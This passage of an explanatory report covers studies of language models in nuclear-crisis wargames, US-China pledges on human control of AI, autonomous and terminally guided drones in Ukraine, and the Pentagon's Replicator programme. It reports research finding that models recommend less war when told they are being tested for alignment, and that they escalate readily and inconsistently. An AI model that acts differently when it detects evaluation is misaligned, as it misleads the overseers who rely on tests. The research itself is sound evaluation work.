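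The simulated experts stated a preference and agreed with one another, hardly arguing, in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A commander who asked such a model to play both a cautious adviser and a bold one might get much the same advice from each.

### The nuclear crises of 2026

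The political scientist Kenneth Payne tested newer models in longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice.

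| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic strikes or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, and Gemini chose it once. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which pushed a lesser nuclear move to the top of the scale. The second row may overstate how often the models fired weapons, because it includes every move above tactical use, and some of those are threats.

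Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves led the opponent to back down only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level every time and won six of those eight games, whereas without a deadline it reached that level 17% of the time and lost every game. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

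The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), tests models without opponents. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues work for the research institute CSIS and for Scale AI, which sells Donovan to the American military. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

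In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model.

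The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations, and for DeepSeek-V3.2 that share was 42%. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced a different kind of answer. The instability seems a more solid finding than any average because it doesn't depend on a theory about what the right answer was.

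### How far to trust the games

A model that detects a safety test may look more peaceful than it would be in a real headquarters. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered every model's average, and the overall average fell to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 models afterward.

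A test's design can also make models appear more willing to escalate. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, and so presented the decision as a move in a board game. The prompt mentioned no victims and told the models that their leaders expected to win. In one version, the country was already winning and its opponent could not retaliate, yet GPT-5.2 launched in every English run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%. Like people, models may do things in a board game that they would not do when advising a government.

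Prompts and model settings affect the result. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, Sonnet's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. An instruction to reason in Japanese, added to the same English prompt, brought it to 37%. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, cut it by 48%.

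Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature. Their result shows that a careful staff could remove much of the problem with almost no effort. But a staff that wants options for a strike will write a different prompt, and if fewer than 50 extra words can halve escalation, different wording could presumably increase it. Even under the best settings, the average escalation score rose over the 14 days.

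Some of the evidence conflicts. In an earlier paper by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models could negotiate, match the other side or escalate, and they escalated once in more than 700 decisions. The 2026 games had opponents that retaliated and a winner at the end, which may explain the difference. Recommendations also vary with the country a model advises, but not consistently. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often recommended more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. In the nuclear benchmark, the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations, about 10%, and North Korea the most, 31%. Some of this may reflect real doctrine, since several models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

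The models Rivera tested are obsolete, so their rates of nuclear escalation are not a sound basis for judging current models. The newer studies suggest that the problem persists in a different form, with fluent arguments for nuclear threats replacing occasional bizarre violence. More models have come out since those studies, and their behaviour would have to be measured separately.

Human players escalate too. In the Taiwan game, 65% of the expert teams that began with de-escalation still turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they decided without a simulated discussion. But Rivera and colleagues cite earlier games in which people were more cautious than the models they tested. The nuclear studies of 2026 had no human players for comparison. Leaders in real crises have not used nuclear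 weapons since 1945, which is reassuring, but Payne points out that this record is short and may owe something to luck.

Games like these can show that a model is capable of making a particular recommendation, that it changes its answer for no good reason, or that it differs from another model under identical conditions. They cannot establish the probability of a war. Small rates also add up over a long crisis. If every answer had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use and two models played 15 turns each, nuclear weapons would be used in about 45% of games.

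None of these studies included the experiment most relevant to AI advisers, in which a person receives a model's recommendation and then has to decide. An experienced commander might discard a reckless suggestion, in which case the models' tendencies would matter little. But a list of five options, two of them nuclear, might make a conventional strike look moderate. Jensen and colleagues list this kind of study as future work.

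### Less time, or better information

Even consistently good advice could make a crisis more dangerous by speeding it up. Suppose two governments each need a day to prepare a response, and a neutral diplomat needs twelve hours to carry an offer between them. The offer arrives before either response is ready. If software cuts the preparation to an hour and the two sides take turns, they can make twelve moves before the diplomat arrives. Each move may be sensible by itself. For example, one side scatters its missiles so that they would survive an attack, and the other sees missiles leaving their bases and puts its bombers on alert.

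In October 1962 President Kennedy and many of his advisers leaned at first towards bombing the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. After nearly a week of discussion they settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev time to back down. If Kennedy had received a complete strike plan on the first afternoon, bombing would have been the easiest option to carry out, though he could still have rejected it. Elbaum and Panter, who favour using AI models, accept that leaders sometimes need to slow a crisis down.

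A government can of course spend the time it saves on thinking. Whether it does so will depend partly on what it believes about the other side. If it expects an attack plan from its rival within the hour, waiting looks risky, and both governments may hurry even though both would rather not. (The danger of weapons that react to one another at machine speed is related, but here people approve every step.)

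Better information can also make escalation less likely. Suppose missile launchers leave their garrison, and analysts take two days to discover that the same units leave every October for an exercise. A program that searches ten years of satellite pictures could find the pattern in minutes, before anyone launches bombers. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A quick check against other sensors would have given him more evidence for that judgement. Lamparth and colleagues add that cheap simulated games could help governments find ways a war might start by accident, before a crisis begins.

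A government that learns its rival's missiles are harmless today may relax, but one that learns exactly where all of them are might think about destroying them first. Still, software that helps establish what is happening seems safer to buy than software that proposes a response, because an analyst can check a claim about an October exercise against old photographs, but nobody can check a recommended nuclear threat that way.

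### What governments have promised

Markey's bill did not become law, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists it as defunct. Fox News reported that he also offered its ban as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 contains a milder statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

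The Pentagon's policy was already broader on paper. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which the bill quotes, it promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends that promise to the warnings and assessments that reach the president, but does not exclude AI from producing them.

Before President Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that the two would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons. They made no such pledge, and the White House's written summary mentioned only government talks on the risks of advanced AI.

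The pledge on nuclear weapons came a year later, in Lima. The two leaders agreed that any use of nuclear weapons should stay under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. In *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries. He also said it did not arise from fear that either was about to hand its weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

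Each government put this commitment in writing in its own version, but neither signed a treaty. The commitment doesn't define human control or include a way to check compliance, and it covers only the decision itself. A president who chose a nuclear strike from three options that a model had drafted would still be keeping the promise. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said something similar, all except Israel and North Korea.

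Trump and Xi returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026, where Xi urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen in November.

Most of what is known about the military part of the Shenzhen talks comes from a television interview. On November 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes a narrower sentence from the same interview: "the SI should not be allowed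 to be autonomous for major military actions". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for advanced AI.) A drone choosing a single truck would be covered by the first version but probably not by the second.

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not include Bessent's details about military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

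## Ukraine: drones that complete an attack without a radio link

By 2023 both armies in Ukraine were flying small explosive drones into trucks, trenches and tanks. Pilots steered these first-person-view (FPV) drones by radio, wearing goggles that showed the drone's camera view. The radio link was the weak point, and both sides tried to replace it with software that could finish the attack.

### How jamming breaks an attack

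A Ukrainian team that wants to hit a Russian truck with a first-person-view (FPV) drone needs three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. As the drone descends towards the truck, hills and buildings can block its radio signal. If the truck carries a jammer, the pilot may lose the video seconds before the drone arrives.

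A jammer transmits on the frequencies that the drone uses. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares the effect to trying to follow one rapper while another performs at the same speed. Some drones are programmed to fly on when jammed, while others go back to the last place where they had a good signal. The officer's unit can keep the second kind circling until they run out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off. The unit has also tried *spoofing*, which means sending false commands that the drone accepts as its operator's.

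The most detailed public account of the Ukrainian response is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 and based on dozens of interviews with officials, soldiers and manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs up to 15 seconds to cross that distance. In that time, a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 150 metres, so a drone that just flies straight on will miss.

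Pilots often miss even when nobody is jamming the signal. The signal can lag by up to two or three seconds, long enough for a truck to move 20 or 30 metres. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15% of the time, and that very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time.

### Locking on to an image

Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. Manufacturers told CSIS that one of the most widely used systems is the VGI-9, which works as follows:

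1. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area and watches the signal quality on the screen. If jamming starts on the way, a cruise control can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
3. The pilot finds the truck in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it. *No further human decision is needed after this.*
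4. The software flies the drone into the selected point. The pilot can still nudge the aim if the link survives.

A simple tracker stores the patch of the picture that contains the truck. In every new frame, perhaps 30 times a second, it searches near the old position for the patch most like the stored one. It keeps updating the stored patch because the truck looks bigger as the drone approaches. The drone turns according to the truck's position in the picture. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a truck 64 pixels to the right of the centre is about 11 degrees to the right.

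A drone that always points straight at a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind. Missile designers solved this problem decades ago with *proportional navigation*:

turn rate = *N* × rate at which the direction to the target changes

*N* is usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the truck changes by 2 degrees a second and *N* is 3, the drone turns at 6 degrees a second. Once the direction stops changing while the distance shrinks, the drone and the truck are on a collision course.

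A basic tracker can do this without identifying the object, so if the pilot selected a haystack, it would follow that as closely as a truck.

### Following, recognising and choosing

News reports about "AI drones" often merge three functions that have quite different legal and moral implications:

| Function | What the software does | Who picks the individual target | Under the Pentagon's definition |
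|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Keeps the drone aimed at one object | The pilot | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Recognising | Labels objects as tanks, trucks or people | Depends on who or what acts on the label | Not enough to decide |
| Choosing | Picks an object and attacks it | The software | Autonomous weapon |

A drone that loses its radio link after the pilot has chosen the target is still semi-autonomous, like the Javelin missile. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, makes a similar distinction, noting that drones with machine-learning features still generally need an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

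A lost lock can make it unclear whether a drone is autonomous. Suppose the truck drives behind a barn and a different truck comes out on the other side. If the tracker locks on to the new one, the drone will hit a vehicle that nobody selected. The designers could instead make the drone fly into the ground when it loses its target, but this would waste more drones. A buyer who wants to know whether a drone is autonomous would have to ask what it does when it loses its target.

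One product can perform more than one of these functions. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit the size of a bar of soap, recognises several types of target and locks on from a kilometre away, according to CSIS. Its maker uses open-source autopilot software that can carry instructions to find and attack targets within a set zone. If the kit used those instructions and no person confirmed the target, it would turn an ordinary drone into an autonomous weapon.

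### The claims of 2023

In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using a quadcopter called the Saker Scout to attack without supervision, and described this as the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". The Decoder's *Ukraine deploys AI powered autonomous attack drone* summarises the report. The Scout carried three kilograms of explosives and had a range of twelve kilometres. An operator could fly it by hand, use it for reconnaissance or send it to attack alone. In autonomous mode it attacked only objects such as tanks, but these attacks could still kill the crews inside. There were no confirmed casualties.

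According to Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, the developers confirmed the unsupervised strikes to Forbes a few days later and said that the Scout could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* played down the drone by comparing it to artillery, but a gunner chooses where a shell will land, while the Scout supposedly chose its own targets.

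The evidence for these strikes was the drone maker's own confirmation. About a year and a half later, CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. It also found that Ukrainians often used the word "autonomous" for any uncrewed machine, which makes it hard to know what the company meant.

Russia's Lancet, a winged drone that circles before diving on its target, attracted similar claims that autumn. According to a summary on the website Best of AI, it appeared to have a new "target lock" mode with automated object recognition. A box around a tank in Lancet video is good evidence that software is following the tank, but viewers cannot tell from it whether the operator or the software put the box there. Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia computers in Lancet wreckage that were powerful enough to recognise vehicles, but this is only weak evidence of what program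 the computers were running.

At the end of October, Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (2023) relayed another such report from ISW. A drone that identifies a target does not necessarily decide to attack it. The safest conclusion is that in 2023 both sides had drones that could follow a target and probably some that could recognise one. There was little evidence that any of them chose targets unaided in combat.

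### Finding targets with fused data

AI was already useful in finding the targets. Delta, Ukraine's digital battlefield map, began in 2016 as a volunteer project, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. It combines drone video, satellite pictures, sound sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. (American staffs supporting Ukraine had their own system, Maven.)

CSIS describes how a team called Avengers built the image recognition for Delta. In 2022 the team trained its models on footage from cameras along main roads used by Russian columns. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, the columns disappeared and the models became much less useful. The team switched to drone footage and found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, were more accurate than one large one. The team tests its models on separate pictures that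 include tanks under nets and in bushes.

Other programs handle sound and text. Zvook, a network of microphones, detects drones and missiles and usually puts them on the map within 12 seconds. CSIS gives its false-positive rate as 1.6%, without saying whether that is a share of the alarms or of all the sounds the network picks up, and the two rates could differ greatly. Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts names and places. Its founder estimates that it saves 99% of the human labour, but this does not measure how accurate the transcripts are. Drone crews can check some of the results by flying to the location.

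### Hit rates, costs and numbers

Most of the figures on autonomy come from people who make, buy or fight these drones. The estimate for Russia's V2U, a winged attack drone that first appeared at the front in 2025, comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered examples. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes him. The highest figure for drones of all kinds comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

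| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes that succeed without autonomous navigation | 10–20% | CSIS, from interviews |
| Strikes that succeed with it | 70–80% | CSIS, from interviews |
| Price of a guidance module for an FPV drone | $50–100 | The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker, through CSIS |
| AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 | 10,000, against nearly 2 million drones built | CSIS |
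| V2Us that Russia used per day, May 2025 | 30–50 | Beskrestnov |
| Drones' share of strikes, with or without AI, 2026 | About 80% of missions on both sides; over 95% of battlefield strikes | CSIS; Fedorov |

If the hit rates are right, the modules save far more than they cost. If a plain drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs an average of about $3,300 (500 / 0.15). With a $75 module and a 75% hit rate, the average falls to about $770 (575 / 0.75). CSIS gives a similar comparison, with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

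The rates are somewhat uncertain because nobody has published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the module, and the manufacturers CSIS interviewed have a commercial interest in the results. A hit also means landing within what operators call a "reasonable" radius, so the drone may strike the tank without destroying it. But the improvement is so large that a stricter test would probably confirm much of it.

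Only a small share of Ukraine's drones had AI. The 10,000 that Ukraine began buying amount to about 0.5% of its 2024 production. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a November 2024 Reuters report published by The Christian Science Monitor, found dozens of AI systems in use, but only on a small part of the fleet. Fedorov's 95% figure, which is sometimes quoted in arguments about killer robots, counts every drone, including those that a pilot steers all the way.

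### Drones that choose

The V2U is the best-documented candidate for an autonomous weapon in this war. It is about 1.2 metres across, flies for up to an hour and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead that can wreck a vehicle, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts through which an operator could control the drones. Observers have seen V2Us select targets independently and fly in groups, apparently recognising one another by painted markings.

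This is stronger evidence than the UN panel had for the Kargu-2 in Libya, where the dispute was about a software setting. An operator with no radio connection cannot have picked a truck during the flight. The operator could have entered a fixed target's coordinates beforehand, but that would not explain how the drone selected a target independently.

CSIS nevertheless says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. CSIS expects the machine to plan its own route and decide how to strike, which is a stricter standard than the Pentagon's. Under the Pentagon's definition, the V2U is an autonomous weapon if it picks the vehicle to attack, even if a soldier plans its whole route and chooses the area it searches.

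Ukraine may have gone further as early as 2024, in a test that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to New Scientist in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications in "Terminator mode", searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

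Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine also prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. But Ukraine openly buys terminal guidance, which is hard to reconcile with such a ban, so the actual rule is probably narrower. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the test used autonomous weapons against people, and no human checked whether anyone in the area was wounded, surrendering or a civilian.

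In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that such weapons did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years.

### The argument from survival

Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and its officers told CSIS that they want machines to replace people in direct combat wherever possible. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People still steered all the machines remotely. Autonomy could let the same number of people run more attacks. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use a self-guiding drone in half an hour to a day, while earlier drones required long flying practice.

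These are serious reasons for a country under invasion. If a $75 module lets a crew stop a tank by exposing itself to enemy fire once instead of six times, more Ukrainians would die without it. But this mostly supports software that follows a target the pilot has already selected, since the reported rise in hit rates comes from drones used that way. To justify drones that also choose their targets, Ukraine would have to show that needing fewer pilots, or being able to attack beyond the range of any radio link, outweighs the additional mistakes.

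### Fibre-optic drones and other answers to jamming

Fibre-optic drones are relevant to the claim that jamming leaves no alternative to autonomy, because a pilot can control them without a radio signal. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the fibre carries the picture back to the pilot and the pilot's commands to the drone. Russia began using these drones in 2024, notably in its Kursk region, and Ukraine soon followed. The picture stays clear down to the ground, so the pilot can check the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, which is more human control than an ordinary FPV drone allows.

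A fibre-guided drone can fly only as far as its spool allows. A ten-kilometre spool weighs a kilogram or more, which leaves less weight for explosives, and the fibre can snag on trees or break. Each drone also still needs a skilled pilot, so fibre does not ease the shortage of pilots.

Radio engineers have other ways to counter jamming. The American V-BAT reconnaissance drone, which had previously relied on hopping between frequencies, passed a Ukrainian test against seven powerful jammers in 2024. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes mesh networks in Russia's long-range attack drones. Each drone can relay signals for the others, so an operator can watch video from a drone over Kyiv and steer the drone towards a particular building.

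Within about twenty kilometres of the front, then, jamming alone does not force an army to give up human control. Further away, human control is harder to maintain, because a fibre-optic cable cannot stretch across a country and a mesh network needs enough drones in the air to relay the signal. The case for drones that choose their own targets is therefore stronger for long-range attacks, which often hit cities.

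### Wrong targets, surrender and imitation

On December 2, 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. One analyst she cites counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones in daylight over 48 hours and believes that Russia is using the raids to calibrate its optical guidance. Beskrestnov, by now an adviser to President Zelensky, said that when Ukraine jams the drones, those running the standard program keep searching for a target while they have fuel, and those running another program strike wherever they happen to be, according to Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report.

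The next day a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential district and killed at least four people. The strike does not show that software chose the roof, since Russia also hits civilian buildings deliberately. But if Beskrestnov is right, defenders must either leave a drone alone and let it reach its assigned target, or jam it and let it find another one among apartment blocks.

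ZIR can recognise infantry, civilian cars and minivans, among other objects. Soldiers in Ukraine travel in civilian vans, but so do families and medics, so even correctly recognising a van is not enough to determine whether it may be attacked.

Surrender is harder still. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The pilots saw him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he survived. Once a drone has locked on to a soldier and lost its link, its pilot can no longer respond to such a gesture, though neither can a gunner who has already fired a shell. If a drone searches an area alone, nobody sees the gesture at all. Small Wars Journal adds that such drones may leave no video or operator logs, so investigators might never learn that someone had tried to surrender.

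Armed groups could copy much of this technology. Kryzhanivska reports that the Russian systems run on widely available parts, including a small computer that costs about $100. Programmers publish free tracking software, and the Islamic State was already dropping grenades from shop-bought drones over Mosul in 2016. Ukrainian companies encrypt their programs, which CSIS says slows copying significantly, whereas an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. Encryption protects the better classifiers, but a group willing to hit the wrong targets has little need for them.

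## Replicator and AI-flown aircraft: the argument from numbers and speed

Ukraine's cheap drones also impressed the Pentagon. On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China in the western Pacific. The next month, software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights over California against one flown by a human. Supporters of Replicator argued that the United States needed autonomy to field enough machines, while those who favored AI-flown aircraft argued that people react too slowly.

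### Mass against mass

Hicks said in the speech that China's biggest advantage was mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). The United States would respond with machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Pentagon called them *attritable*, meaning cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Many of the systems Hicks imagined in a second speech would not be weapons. The systems included solar-powered sensors floating at sea, ground robots carrying supplies, and satellites launched scores at a time, according to the summary in U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023).

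Large numbers of cheap machines make it harder for an enemy to cripple a force by hitting a few expensive ships. They can also force the enemy to spend more on defence than the attack costs. In testimony to Congress in October 2023 (CNAS, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*), Paul Scharre gave the example of the Orlan-10, a Russian reconnaissance drone that costs about $100,000. Ukrainian troops often let it fly past because shooting it down would use up a scarce missile. If that missile cost $1 million, the defender would spend ten times what the attacker lost. The attacker loses this advantage once the defender has a cheap gun or jammer that works.

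Scharre called Replicator necessary because American ships and aircraft had become so expensive that the armed forces could buy fewer and fewer of them, and because major weapons programmes took 11 years on average to produce something troops could use. He also warned that officials would be tempted to keep adding requirements until Replicator's systems were no longer cheap.

A contest in cheap drones might suit China better, though. Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman acknowledge in their history of the initiative that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts (Hicks and Sherman (2026), in *Move Fast and Scale*). But Taiwan's defenders would not have to match China drone for drone. China would have to send a large invasion fleet across at least 130 kilometres of water, and the defenders would only have to sink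 enough of it to stop the invasion. This seems the better argument for Replicator, but it requires weapons that can reach the fleet. The Switchblade 600, the first weapon the Pentagon named, has a range of about 40 kilometres, so troops would need to have it on Taiwan or nearby before the fighting started.

### How many operators a swarm needs

A Ukrainian team of three to six people flies one attack drone at a time. If American forces worked that way, 5,000 drones in the air would need 15,000 to 30,000 people, defeating the initiative's aim of saving personnel. Each drone would also need a radio link that China would try to jam. The War Zone (2023) reported that Hicks wanted systems that would keep working when bandwidth was "limited, intermittent, degraded, or denied".

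Putting one operator in charge of many drones reduces the time for each decision. Suppose every drone needs a decision from a person once every two minutes, perhaps about its route or an object on its camera:

| Drones in the air | Time per decision with one operator | Operators needed to allow 30 seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 12 seconds | 3 |
| 100 | 1.2 seconds | 25 |
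| 1,000 | 0.12 seconds | 250 |

A single operator overseeing 1,000 drones would have no time to decide anything. Allowing 30 seconds for each decision would require 250 operators, or 750 if they worked in three shifts.

Most of these decisions do not involve force, and software could make them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 drones carry warheads and each attacks once. If the attacks are spread over an hour, ten officers dividing the work have three minutes for each attack. If all 200 drones must strike within the same minute to overwhelm a fleet's defences, the officers have three seconds for each. They could still assign particular ships to the drones before launch if they knew where the ships were.

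A large swarm has to fly itself, but its size alone does not require it to choose its own targets. Commanders would have a much stronger reason to let it choose if the targets were unknown at launch, the attacks had to be simultaneous, and jamming had cut the communication links. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) still lists how many people are needed to run thousands of these systems as an open question for Congress.

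### What Replicator delivered

Replicator's deadline was August 2025. A former officer of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated the initiative, said that "hundreds" of systems had reached troops by the time he left that June and that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service also reports hundreds, citing one former official. Hicks and Sherman say that the initiative was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they do not know whether it met its goal. Judging by the public evidence, Replicator probably missed the goal by a wide margin, though the Pentagon has kept most details secret.

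The goal was also modest by the standards of Ukraine, which was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to an estimate that Scharre cited. At that rate, 5,000 drones would last about two weeks. (The comparison is rough, because Replicator also included larger machines, reportedly among them an uncrewed submarine.)

Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years. Hicks had promised to use existing money in the first year, but Congress passed that year's budget six months late, which made the money harder to find. The initiative did speed up decisions, as Hicks approved the first group of systems less than four months after her announcement, while the Pentagon normally takes one to two years to match weapons to needs. Congress also put far more money into similar systems in 2025, between $4 billion and $8 billion by Hicks and Sherman's estimate, though neither is a neutral judge.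 The initiative seems to have changed budgets more than the equipment troops had in 2025.

It is also unclear how autonomous the weapons were. The systems the Pentagon confirmed include the Altius-600. In 2023, the manufacturer's chief executive said that operators of this family of drones had to approve each attack. The second group of purchases put more emphasis on software that lets different machines work together, which could eventually reduce the operators' role.

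### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2024 the Pentagon gave Replicator a second task, defending bases against small drones. By September 2025 the original programme had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command, and the counter-drone work had gone to a separate task force. In July 2026, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth ordered another reorganisation, creating a manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership.

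On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would have some of the powers of a military service and would both buy and operate drones, so that the people using a drone could get it changed quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Peniston (2026) wrote in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that it would be the country's twelfth combatant command. Each service would set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

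The planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army. The command's mission, according to a November 30 memo, is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces while "winning the cost exchange". The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027. The command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act (Vincent).

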